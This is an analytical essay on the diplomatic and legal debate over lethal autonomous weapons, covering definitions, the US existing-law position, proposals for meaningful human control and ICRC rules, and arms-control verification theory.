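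The government also had a substantive argument, which was that a definition based on functions classifies a weapon by what it could do, even if its users never let it act alone. Such definitions do cover many weapons. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness accepted that his organisation's definition would include air defences on warships, and even a mine, as a very rudimentary autonomous weapon. A state that does not want a treaty can therefore argue against one under either a narrow or a broad definition. It can say that the weapons covered by a narrow definition do not exist, or that a ban based on a broad one would include useful weapons that have existed for decades.

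### After the demanding definitions

Britain has since dropped the requirement to understand intent. Its June 2022 policy, as Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* reports, treats as unacceptable any system that identifies, selects and attacks targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This brings weapons like Harpy into the discussion but lets the government decide how much involvement the context requires. In Geneva, the United Kingdom's *Characterization of LAWS* argued for a "characterisation" of the weapons instead of a definition, as the United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) had recommended six years earlier. China has been less explicit. Its *Working paper* (2025) calls for substantive progress but neither repeats nor withdraws the five characteristics.

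Stop Killer Robots has kept its name, but it too now asks states for a broad characterisation of autonomous weapons and wants the word "lethal" removed. It considers the wording that the GGE on LAWS had provisionally agreed in its rolling text by December 2025 sufficient. That wording describes what a weapon can do, not what it understands, and Harpy appears to fit it. The United Kingdom (2025) credited the rolling text with much of the recent progress.

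This later history makes it less likely that imagery was the main cause of delay. Rosert and Sauer thought that by 2020 the Group's attention to how people and machines share the work of targeting had already "put a damper on" the futurism of the killer robot. Six years later, although a functional description was under discussion and Britain's old definition was gone, the parties still put off deciding whether an instrument would be binding. Delay in the first years may still have done more harm than the same delay would today, because armies then had fewer such weapons to give up.

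## The view that autonomous weapons are tools under existing law

The United States has argued against a treaty without relying on a narrow definition of autonomous weapons. Its 2012 definition covers munitions that armies already have. Yet in March 2026 it still opposed new binding rules on the ground that existing law is enough (Al-Monitor, 2026). In the American view, an autonomous weapon is something people use, however much of the targeting its software performs, and the law of war already binds those people.

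This position is convenient for the United States, which has the world's largest military budget. It is also a serious legal argument, and many people who want a treaty accept most of it.

### The American argument

The details are in the United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), a paper on the eleven principles that the parties to the CCW had endorsed the year before. Put together with what American delegates have since said in Geneva, the reasoning is as follows:

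1. The law of war imposes duties on states, on the parties to a conflict and on individuals.
2. A weapon is none of these, so it cannot keep or break a duty, whatever its software does.
3. The people who design, buy, launch and command a weapon keep all their duties when they use it.
4. The law therefore already covers autonomous weapons, and states should work on applying it well, through legal reviews, testing and training, instead of adding prohibitions.

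An autonomous missile may home in on a target that an operator has chosen, and software may advise a commander about what to strike. Campaigners worry most about weapons that select and engage targets nobody knew of when the operator switched them on. The United States considers even their use lawful under certain conditions. The commander must either use the weapon in an area that is a military objective, or intend it to hit only military objectives, such as incoming missiles, and know that it does so reliably. The commander must also judge that the expected civilian harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage, considering who will be in the area while the weapon is operating and how well it performs. Finally, the commander must take feasible precautions, such as warning ships, monitoring the weapon, or choosing torpedoes that sink if they miss.

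These are real constraints, and none of them depends on what the weapon understands. But according to the paper, the law judges a decision by the information available at the time, and an accident or malfunction that harms civilians is not in itself a violation. Together, these rules mean that an autonomous weapon could kill a busload of civilians without anybody having broken the law. The same is true of an artillery shell with a faulty fuse, but the more complicated the software, the more often an officer will be able to say honestly that he did not foresee what it would do.

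Much therefore depends on the legal review of a weapon before it reaches the officer. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States recommends thorough reviews of this kind, in which lawyers join the project early, base their expectations on realistic tests, and review the weapon again when engineers modify it or commanders find a new use for it. But the United States has not joined the protocol, and it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which would bind it even as a non-party. It calls the reviews "good practice". So, by its own account, existing law does not require it to carry out one of the main safeguards in its case for existing law. Each government also reviews its own weapons, and the paper recommends sharing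 the lessons only as far as military and commercial secrecy allow, so a rival has no way of knowing how good American reviews are.

### The principle against anthropomorphism

One of the eleven principles is that these technologies "should not be anthropomorphized" when states draft policy. The Group of Governmental Experts had already put this principle on a provisional list in 2018.

The American commentary gives a technical reason and a legal one. The technical reason is that people who think of a machine as a kind of person may misjudge what it can do. An operator might trust a weapon to notice a school bus because any soldier would, while a critic might assume that a weapon must read intentions to find a tank. Governments can make the same mistake, as Britain did in its 2017 definition, which required a machine to understand a commander's intent.

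In law, an autonomous weapon may seem to take some of the blame away from its user, because we often treat another person's free choice as shifting responsibility. If a man leaves his gun on the table and a guest picks it up and shoots somebody, most of the blame moves to the guest. The United States denies that a weapon can ever shift responsibility in this way, because machines are not "intervening moral agents". It adds that a smart weapon can no more violate the law than a dumb one can.

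The United States concludes that the commander made the decision. This contradicts the most disputed point in the argument from dignity, Heyns's conclusion that nobody fit to make the decision had made it.

Some campaigners for a treaty also dislike language that treats weapons as agents. Richard Moyes wrote *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) for the disarmament group Article 36. He thinks the guiding principle against such language adds little, since most people who talk this way do so by accident, but calls it "probably a useful reminder". He faults some organisations on his own side for saying that autonomous weapons will be unable to apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Applying that rule is a human duty, and complaining that a machine cannot do it implies that it was the machine's job. The same objection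 applies to much of *Losing Humanity*, which compares robots with soldiers.

Moyes rejects the idea that autonomous weapons must create an accountability gap, in which a machine causes unlawful harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. He thinks any such gap is the result of people organising their armed forces badly. But he expects some of them to do so, and he does not conclude that existing arrangements are adequate. An army might authorise a system to act so freely that its commander could not reasonably control the results but would still have to answer for them under the chain of command. He warns that as officers get used to such systems, responsibility and accountability may both become so spread out across the organisation that no one holds either.

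Reports from Gaza lend this worry some support. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Israeli operators often spent about twenty seconds on each target that the Lavender system proposed, and frequently did little more than approve its recommendations, although the system reportedly had a ten percent error rate. Lavender only advised, and the people who authorised every strike kept full legal responsibility, but twenty seconds is hardly long enough to form a judgement. Refusing to call the machine an agent prevents operators from blaming it, but does not give them more time to assess each target.

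### Whether autonomy can protect civilians

The United States also argues that these weapons might do good. Its *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), a statement to the Group, describes using the new technologies for humanitarian benefit as one of the principal challenges before the talks. The United States lists several possible benefits in its commentaries: munitions could destroy or deactivate themselves, sensors could make soldiers more aware of nearby civilians, software could better forecast an attack's effects, and automated targeting could make weapons more accurate. Machines could also reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence, presumably because a robot under fire can wait.

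Moyes accepts that some new weapons may pose less risk to civilians than the weapons they replace. But he objects to the relevant guiding principle, which refers to using the technology in "upholding compliance" with the law. He points out that soldiers can always comply by calling off the attack. He adds that the governments promoting this argument do not usually admit that their commanders are currently breaking the law, so it is unclear what problem the technology would solve. The American commentary, written a year later, partly answers this by saying that autonomy could also prevent deaths that occur when everyone obeys the law, which permits many such deaths.

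Nathan Wood, a philosopher of military ethics, takes the argument furthest. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood 2026), he imagines an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians work there, and a few dozen more are in the office building next door. He stipulates that destroying the centre would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker has a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, and a small armed drone, which recognises uniforms very reliably but weapons less reliably. The drone would kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

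Many people will feel that the drone does something worse than the bomb, even though it kills fewer civilians. The drone singles out a cleaner and shoots her, while the bomb kills her because she happens to be in the building. Singling her out looks like a breach of the principle of distinction, which forbids making civilians the object of attack.

Wood replies that the principle governs attacks, which are acts of violence, and that only an agent can act. The drone merely "executes processes" on the commander's behalf, so the commander is the one attacking the command centre, whichever weapon he picks. A bomb cannot distinguish a cleaner from a colonel at all, and nobody thinks this alone makes every bombing indiscriminate. The law also requires attackers to choose the feasible means that will do the least harm to civilians, so Wood concludes that dropping the bomb would be illegal if the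 drone is available.

Wood's reply depends on the tool frame, because Wood can dismiss the charge of targeting the cleaner only by denying that the drone attacks anyone. This seems reasonable for a drone in a single building, but less convincing for one that searches a whole province for a month, since it is hard to say what its commander has attacked by launching it. Wood concedes that a weapon without limits of time and place could endanger large areas, and that what matters is whether a weapon is predictable enough for its mission. That would be a reason for such limits, which are among the rules that treaty supporters want.

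The example also depends on the attacker using one weapon or the other. If he would never have dropped a bomb in the middle of a city, the drone adds three to five civilian deaths and prevents none. Wood's numbers are hypothetical, and the American list describes what the technology could do. Whether autonomous weapons will spare civilians in practice depends on how often armies use them in place of more harmful weapons, and how often for attacks they would not otherwise have made.

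Wood is more persuasive about the standards that critics apply. *Losing Humanity* objected that a robot could not work out what a frightened person intends. Wood answers that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, for instance by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, and that machines can recognise those gestures. The law also does not expect every attacker to know as much as an infantryman in the same trench. A pilot, for example, may be unable to see that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight. Wood also notes that most autonomous weapons in use or under development are meant to destroy equipment, such as missiles, aircraft and tanks. Critics often define autonomous weapons broadly enough to include these, but then object as if the weapon were a robot infantryman.

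### Why states ban some tools

Even if all of this is right, states may still have reason to make new law. A landmine is a tool that cannot itself violate the law of war, and the soldiers who lay it have a duty to spare civilians, yet most states have banned anti-personnel mines. The CCW exists to make rules on particular weapons. As the Dutch chair of the Group explained in the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the convention builds on general principles that already prohibit weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause unnecessary suffering. States still wrote protocols on particular weapons. The United States itself tells lawyers who review a new weapon to check for prohibitions on specific types.

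A general rule leaves the judgement to the commander each time. Wood would have the commander ask what the weapon does reliably, what it does badly, and whether it is likely to hit anything unlawful in that place. A ban makes sense when states expect commanders to answer these questions badly, or when nobody else can check their answers. States would have had much less reason to ban mines if soldiers had always mapped, fenced and cleared their minefields. Whether autonomous weapons resemble mines or guided bombs in this respect depends on how armies will use them, and calling them tools does not help to predict that. Wood argues only that the principle of distinction does not already outlaw autonomous weapons as a class, which leaves open whether states should agree to outlaw some of them.

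The United States therefore needs other arguments against new rules. According to the Lieber Institute, it objects that no single standard of control could suit both a gun that shoots down drones and a loitering munition over a crowded city. The United States also argues that fixed standards would handicap its forces against enemies who ignore them, and that too much attention to controlling machines can obscure the accountability of people. Only the last argument has much to do with the weapon being a tool. The argument about enemies could be made against almost any arms control treaty. The objection to a single standard is a good one, but a rule could vary with the circumstances, and more than seventy states supported wording that included "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and offered "good faith human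 judgement and care" instead.

Other participants describe the machine the same way but want a treaty. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records the International Committee of the Red Cross welcoming the Group's statement that accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. In the same speech, the Committee called for a binding protocol and for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. Cuba also wanted a protocol and said that no algorithm could replace the obligations of states and individuals.

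### Russia, India, Israel and the United States in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Russia told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was interested in a substantive discussion of military AI. At the September 2026 meeting it said that humanitarian law applied fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions or prohibitions. It also claimed that the weapons had great advantages that could reduce harm. Russia called human control an important means of ensuring compliance with the law, but it opposed any common rule on such control and wanted each state to choose its form.

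India, by contrast, did not argue at that meeting that existing law was sufficient, and it praised the Group's agreed text as a balanced foundation. It asked for more time to deliberate and for rules that would not impede legitimate research or peaceful uses. It also said, much as the United States had in 2020, that states should avoid stigmatizing emerging technologies. Campaigners have relied on stigma to ban other weapons, so this is partly an objection to their method. Moyes finds it implausible that a treaty would accidentally hold back civilian technology, and notes that the ban on blinding lasers did not. He has more sympathy for the fear that exporters might start withholding technologies with both civilian and military uses, which may be closer to India's concern.

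Israel stressed in September that the Group's report did not settle what kind of instrument would follow. In 2024 it had told the UN that humanitarian law provided a sufficient framework for any future use of these weapons in armed conflict. In November 2026 Reuters listed Israel, the United States and Russia among the big arms producers that opposed binding rules. Turkey takes a similar position. In a UN transcript of 4 September, its delegate says that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards, and that the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

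The United States has moved somewhat on prohibitions. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the American delegate accepted on 3 September that the text should both identify prohibitions and develop regulations, and thought that the current draft did this well. His main concern was that the draft should state the law correctly wherever it presented something as law. Human Rights Watch had complained in January, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), that the draft prohibitions largely repeated existing humanitarian law. Accepting prohibitions of that sort is compatible with the older American view that existing law is enough. In November, JURIST reported, the United States still preferred voluntary norms to a treaty.

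## The view that human control is what should be regulated

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". His government still opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, and its military doctrine held that an aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensor data if its software properly assessed the legal principles. The campaign group Article 36 thought the minister's promise excluded very little. People always set some limits on a weapon's mission, so a government can claim human control over almost any machine. The group's paper *Killer Robots* (April 2013) asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

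The phrase "meaningful human control" offered a way around the dispute over whether autonomous weapons are agents or tools. People who use it agree with the United States that a weapon is a machine and that the law binds only people. They also agree with the campaigners that something is lost when people leave the choice of target to software. They want to regulate how much a commander knows about an attack and how far he can direct or stop it, which doesn't require settling whether the machine "decides" anything. As early as 2014, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argued in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* that the concept let diplomats stop speculating about future technology and specify what they expected of people. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity" that avoids the persistent problem of defining autonomy.

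Article 36 (2016) suggested defining lethal autonomous weapons as those that operate with elements of autonomy and without the necessary human control. Unlike Britain's old definition, this one does not require a machine to understand a commander's intent. The drawback is that nobody can tell which weapons it covers until states agree on how much control is necessary, though they would have to agree on that anyway before they could write a rule.

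### What counts as control

Heather Roff, then a researcher at Oxford, and Richard Moyes set out the idea most fully in a briefing for the Geneva delegates, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They began from two premises:

1. People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever.
2. A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer tells him to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

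Hardly anyone would dispute that force needs some human control, but this rules out almost nothing, because nobody plans a weapon whose mission no human has defined. The premise about the button is more demanding, and it also applies beyond autonomous weapons. The Israeli operators who hurriedly approved Lavender's targets would probably fail the test, but a treaty covering only weapons that select their own targets would not apply to them.

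Roff and Moyes then listed what gives people more control over a technology:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that it behaves as expected, fails without catastrophe and lets its users find out why it did what it did.
- The user has accurate information about the purpose of the attack, the way the weapon works and the place where it will operate.
- A person starts the weapon while that information is still good, and there is some means of stopping it in time. (Roff and Moyes allow another system to do the stopping if events move too fast for a human.)
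- Identifiable people answer for the result, including those in the wider organisation that produced the weapon.

Some human control is exercised before a battle, when engineers design the weapon and armies train its users, and some afterwards, in courts and inquiries. Most of the argument concerns the commander between these stages. How well the commander can predict what a weapon will do depends on where it is used as well as on the machine. According to Article 36, if the surroundings are equally complex, a weapon that works alone for longer or over a wider area is under less control. But a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

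How much human control the law requires also depends on what counts as one attack. Humanitarian law requires people to make certain judgements about each attack, but it does not say how large an attack can be. A commander could therefore call a month-long hunt one attack and claim to have made his legal judgement at the start. Roff and Moyes want to prevent this by requiring control at the tactical level, the lowest at which the law calls for human judgement, and by forbidding a weapon to go from one attack to the next without a human order. They concede that nobody has defined in practical terms where one attack ends, so the strictness of their rule depends on the definition that states eventually accept.

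### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has turned the idea into proposed rules. Since 2021 it has called for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, which diplomats call a two-tier approach. Its fullest legal case is in the position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025). The ICRC rejects agent language as firmly as the United States does and insists that a human always makes the decision to attack, but it draws a conclusion from this that the United States resists.

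The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose its target and probably will not know when or where it will strike. They must therefore be satisfied in advance that any strike it could make while active, anywhere in its area, would be lawful. The ICRC thinks this is possible only if strict limits leave few possible outcomes, and it bases its proposals on that view.

The treaty would prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. Using one would be "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC says the ban would likely cover weapons that incorporate machine learning and certain kinds of swarm.

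It would also prohibit weapons designed or used to target people. A soldier's legal status can change within seconds if he is wounded or surrenders, and the user cannot foresee this when he activates the weapon. Wood thinks that machines can recognise a clear surrender, but the ICRC points out that surrender has no single agreed sign. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. A man laying down his rifle might also look to a sensor much like a man about to shoulder it. Wood's answer works for the clearest gestures, but a weapon that recognises only those will shoot people who surrender in other ways.

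All other autonomous weapons would be subject to restrictions:

- They could strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A hotel where troops are staying would not qualify, because it is a military target only for as long as they use it.
- Rules would limit how long a weapon operates, over how large an area, and how many strikes it can make.
- Commanders could use it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
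- As far as feasible, a person would supervise it and be able to switch it off in time. Where this is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

According to the ICRC, armies already use most of their autonomous weapons roughly as these restrictions would require. They aim the weapons at objects, keep civilians away, and nearly always have an operator watching. The restrictions would therefore require little change at present, which is a good reason to propose them now. Armies may disagree, because they are investing in loitering munitions, swarms and a wider range of targets, which they would have to give up.

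The meaning of "unpredictable" is also unsettled. When the ICRC announced its position, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Defense One (2021) that, if the recommendations gained traction, the debate would turn to terms like this one. The ICRC (2026) has since restated its position, calling for a prohibition on weapons that people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict or explain. "Sufficiently" needs defining as much as "meaningful" did. The prohibition covers much of what armies are now developing if any use of machine learning makes a weapon unpredictable, but it may cover very little if good test results are enough to make a weapon predictable.

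### The same gun at sea and in a city

Many warships carry an automatic gun, such as the American Phalanx, as a last defence against missiles. Once a sailor switches it on, the gun can detect, evaluate and fire at a target within seconds.

Suppose a captain under attack switches on such a gun for ten minutes in open water, far from shipping lanes and air routes. Anything small and fast that heads for the ship is almost certainly a missile, which is military by nature. No civilians are nearby, and an officer can turn the gun off. This use satisfies the ICRC's limits, and the captain has all the information Roff and Moyes ask for.

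Now suppose an army mounts the same gun on a roof in a city to protect a headquarters from rockets, and leaves it on for a week. The software is identical, and the rockets are military targets, as the missile was. But a police helicopter may fly past, shells that miss will land in the city, and the officer who activated the gun on Monday cannot know who will be under its fire on Thursday. The ICRC's rule forbids this use because civilians are present.

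A ban on a type of machine would have to treat both guns alike. An American military lawyer and the ICRC would both distinguish between them, but the lawyer would let the commander judge whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive, while the ICRC would not.

The ICRC's limit is harder to defend if the gun protects a block of flats. In 2014 UNIDIR suggested asking why highly automatic defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down rockets, had caused so little concern. One plausible answer is that they shoot at munitions and save lives. Read literally, the ICRC's limit would rule out an automatic interceptor over a city even when it saved more civilians than it endangered. An army could avoid the limit by having a person approve every shot, because the ICRC would then not define the weapon as autonomous, but there may not be time. Roff and Moyes treat control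 as a matter of degree, so a commander could regain some of it by narrowing the gun's arc of fire or switching it on only when a rocket is on its way. Their approach handles the defence of a city more sensibly, but it is much harder to write into a treaty than "no civilians present".

### Whether the phrase is too vague

A government that opposes a treaty can endorse human control without changing anything, as Britain did before Article 36 added the word "meaningful". When Britain later adopted "context-appropriate human involvement", British campaigners welcomed the government's admission that there was a line to draw but complained that the policy lacked detail (UNA-UK, *New UK position on autonomous weapons*).

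Loose wording can also make opponents of a treaty look like supporters. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), counts the United States and Britain among at least seventy states that have heeded the campaign's call for a treaty requiring meaningful human control. He cites a joint statement from October 2022, but in the passage that the ICRC quotes, the states ask only for "appropriate control, judgment and involvement", and the United States has continued to oppose binding rules.

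Article 36 replies to critics of the word "meaningful" that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open, and that the adjective is there to show that states still have to answer it. According to Roff, Moyes was franker in private and called the phrase a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table. It did well by that standard. UNIDIR reports that many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion at the first Geneva meeting, in May 2014.

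Vagueness can help to start a negotiation but make it hard to finish. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Frank Sauer supports a binding duty to retain meaningful human control, but says that it is difficult to codify because it needs new diplomatic language and because states do not want to give up the military value of autonomy. A treaty on control has to describe a relation between a commander, a machine and a place, whereas a treaty on landmines can name the object it bans.

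Even the two people who developed the concept of meaningful human control together understand it differently. Article 36 said in its *Remarks to session on 'Characteristics of LAWS'* (2015) that it would be very difficult to show such control over fully autonomous weapons, and that it did not see the phrase as a framework for developing them. Roff came to think that the phrase means essentially the same as the American standard, "appropriate human judgment", which permits such weapons under certain conditions. If she is right, a state could accept the phrase without changing what it does.

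### Whether people can exercise control

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, doubts that the control people want is possible. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, she rejects the assumption that technology is only a tool, because it also changes how its users think and what they expect. (Her example is the telephone, which altered people's attention once it became a smartphone.) She sees three obstacles to control:

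- People tend to trust a computer's answer and not to look for evidence against it, above all when they have to act fast.
- An AI system works from data that may be incomplete or wrongly labelled, and even its programmers may be unable to follow its calculations.
- The main attraction of these weapons is speed, which leaves operators little time to intervene. Phalanx is one of her examples.

Schwarz still thinks the concept is useful for making law, but she worries that states will agree on a legal standard and then believe they have kept the moral decision in human hands.

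Her argument is strongest against control by approval, in which a person checks each target on a screen. Roff and Moyes already deny that pressing a button is enough. Her argument is weaker against limits that a commander sets beforehand. On the warship, the officer with his hand on the switch probably contributes little, since the gun fires within seconds. The gun is controllable because the sea around it is empty, which doesn't depend on anyone's alertness.

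Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who does not exist, one who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls fear and anger. In one experiment he describes, American military cadets had to decide quickly whether men were holding guns or harmless objects. They more often mistook a tool for a gun after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In a study of air-defence officers, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

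Heller argues that meaningful human control requires the same imaginary operator. His definition comes from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which in 2014 asked for an operator with full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly. Such an operator may trust the machine too much, and warnings about this may lead him to trust it too little. Heller cites the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner after its operators ignored correct information from their combat system that the aircraft was climbing. The case is also a problem for the limits proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), because it happened at sea, where those limits look easiest to satisfy, and there were still civilians in the air.

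Heller would replace control with what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". People would choose a lawful target or class of targets before the fighting starts, and establish that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. They would then have time to think, away from the noise and fear of combat. Heller expects that machines will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do, and that combat will become too fast for anyone to supervise. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, whose study of air-defence systems he discusses, instead want states to write the conditions for meaningful control into international law and prohibit weapons that cannot meet them.

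Heller is right to insist on comparing machines with real soldiers. Ekelhof similarly noted in a 2018 post for the ICRC that people who talk about retaining human control assume that humans have it now. But certification is closer to what Roff and Moyes proposed than Heller suggests, because they too include design, testing and a commander's judgement before launch. The main disagreement is about what happens after launch. A certificate can establish that a drone reliably recognises a certain truck, but not that the truck will still be carrying soldiers when the drone finds it next week. The calm decision made before launch becomes less reliable the longer the drone flies, which is why the ICRC wants to limit how long such weapons operate and over what area. Heller's certifiers would also usually work for the government that wants the weapon.

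Roff has since argued that both critics and supporters misunderstand the concept, in *Magnifying human confusion*, which the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law published after a conference in Vienna in 2024. She and Moyes used "control" to mean processes and rules for using force. It never required anyone to physically hold the weapon back or press a button for every shot. Nobody has had complete physical control of a weapon after releasing it, whether a stone from a sling or a nuclear missile. She thinks that insisting on a human trigger can do harm if it leads an army to fire an unguided mortar when a more accurate autonomous weapon is available.

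This answers much of Heller's objection, since an institution can work reasonably well even if nobody in it is perfectly rational. It answers Schwarz less completely, because an institution's staff may also defer to software they don't understand. It also raises the complaint about vagueness again, because every modern army has processes and rules, and if these count as control, hardly any government needs to change its conduct.

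Limits on a weapon's operating time, area and targets apply even when the operator is tired, and a government cannot meet them just by writing a procedure. But the ICRC's 2025 paper gives no figures for the hours, the area or the number of strikes, so states would still have to negotiate those. They would also have to check compliance, and UNIDIR asked in 2014 how anyone could verify that a weapon out of radio contact had stopped operating autonomously, and whether its users would reactivate it each time the permitted period ran out.

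## The view that interests and voting rules outweigh wording

Even if states agreed on how long an autonomous weapon may fly and over how large an area, a government that wanted to fly its drones for longer would still have reason to refuse the treaty, or to sign it and cheat. In *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Casey-Maslen (2021) thought a ban was "destined to fail" because most major military powers were already "hell-bent on fielding" the weapons. His argument does not depend on whether people call them killers or tools.

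Many scholars of arms control think the outcome of treaty negotiations depends on how useful a weapon is, whether rivals can check that nobody is cheating, and how many governments have to consent. If they are right, the diplomats in Geneva could have used quite different words since 2014 and reached much the same result.

### What makes a weapon easy to regulate

States have regulated some weapons quickly and failed for decades with others that seem similar. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) surveys attempts to regulate weapons, from poison and the crossbow to nuclear weapons, to find out why. Watts identified six traits of weapons that seem to matter, and thought effectiveness might be the most important. Incendiary weapons cause terrible burns, but they reach soldiers in trenches and bunkers as few other weapons can, and armies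 are still allowed to use them against enemy troops. A medieval Church council banned the crossbow, which threatened the dominance of mounted nobles, but soldiers kept using it. States were more willing to give up gas, which had not proved decisive in the First World War.

Applied to autonomous weapons in 2026, the traits point in different directions:

| Trait | A weapon is easier to regulate if | Autonomous weapons |
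|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | it offers little military advantage | They can attack when jamming cuts the radio link; their wider value is uncertain |
| Novelty | (the record is mixed) | The software is new, but the drones, missiles and guns are familiar |
| Deployment | few armies have it | Automatic air defences are common; drones that hunt independently are not |
| Medical compatibility | field hospitals cannot treat the wounds | They cause ordinary blast and fragment wounds |
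| Disruptiveness | it does not upset the balance of power | Cheap swarms might threaten expensive ships and tanks |
| Notoriety | the public abhors it | Most people have heard of killer robots |

Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also found traits of both kinds. He expected resistance to prevail, especially because the weapons' effectiveness was uncertain, and thought a ban or a widely ratified treaty unlikely in the immediate future. Ten years later neither exists, but this is weak support for his theory because many people would have predicted the same without one.

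Effectiveness explains a ban only if someone measured it beforehand, because any weapon is easy to call ineffective once armies have given it up. Landmines also fit the theory poorly, since they were useful and armies had laid them in great numbers. Watts accepts that "patient and persistent lobbying" can make even such a weapon easier to regulate by raising its notoriety. This concedes a good deal to the campaigners, because notoriety is the only trait on his list that a name can change. But he adds that the United States, Russia and China, which had invested most in mines and cluster munitions, continued to resist bans even as the stigma grew.

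### Inspectors who see too much

Rivals could save money by agreeing to stop an arms race, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But an inspector who can confirm that a base contains no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

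Their model has one state that might arm in secret and a rival that offers it better terms for not doing so. If we ignore the discount for later periods, cheating does not pay as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer and later withdraw. G is how much better off the cheat is with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the expected profit.

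If S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.2, and the programme has a one-in-ten chance of success, the rival needs to detect a third of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance of success doubles and nothing else changes, the rival needs to detect seven in eight. This probably means autonomy requires close monitoring, because an army that already owns suitable drones may be able to convert them by changing their software. But if the software adds little to what the drones can do in war, G is small and much weaker monitoring will suffice.

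Monitoring can also reveal too much. The more inspectors see, the better their own side would do in a war, and at some point that side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. A deal with inspections is possible only if inspectors can catch cheating without learning that much.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, since spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They failed to limit aircraft, which would have required inspections because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how little it had in its stores, which one British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". That would have shown France that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little.

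The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a way to verify compliance in 1987, when they banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. Early American proposals for inspections "anytime, anywhere" had alarmed both governments. The later plan gave inspectors access to one missile factory, where they could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of permitted ones.

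No comparable sensor exists for autonomy. Satellite images can show how many drones are on an airfield but not which of them will wait for a person's approval before they strike. An inspector would have to examine the software, which might also reveal what the drone recognises and how to fool it, and the owner could install a different version the next day. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could carry out inspections and report only whether a state was complying. But governments would have to believe that no rival had infiltrated it, and the United States reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq to collect intelligence. If the theory is right, rival powers will not agree to limit their stocks of autonomous weapons until somebody finds a way to verify the limits without exposing the code.

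### Drones, reactors and warships

Most weapons are related to civilian technology, and this has not always prevented agreement. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, distinguish two ways this overlap can prevent it. If the military version of a technology looks like the civilian one, states need closer inspection to catch cheating. If the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy, inspectors will see more that a state wants to hide.

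A treaty can still work when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, or when the technology is widely used, as long as it doesn't have both problems. Enrichment plants can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, but governments have let inspectors in because a nuclear programme is fairly isolated from everything else a country does. Ships are widely used, but a battleship doesn't look like a freighter. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both problems a "dead zone". They examined 24 technologies, some in more than one period, and placed five cases there: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970 and drones since 2006. Of these, only biotechnology got a treaty, which covered biological weapons, and states had no reliable way to verify it.

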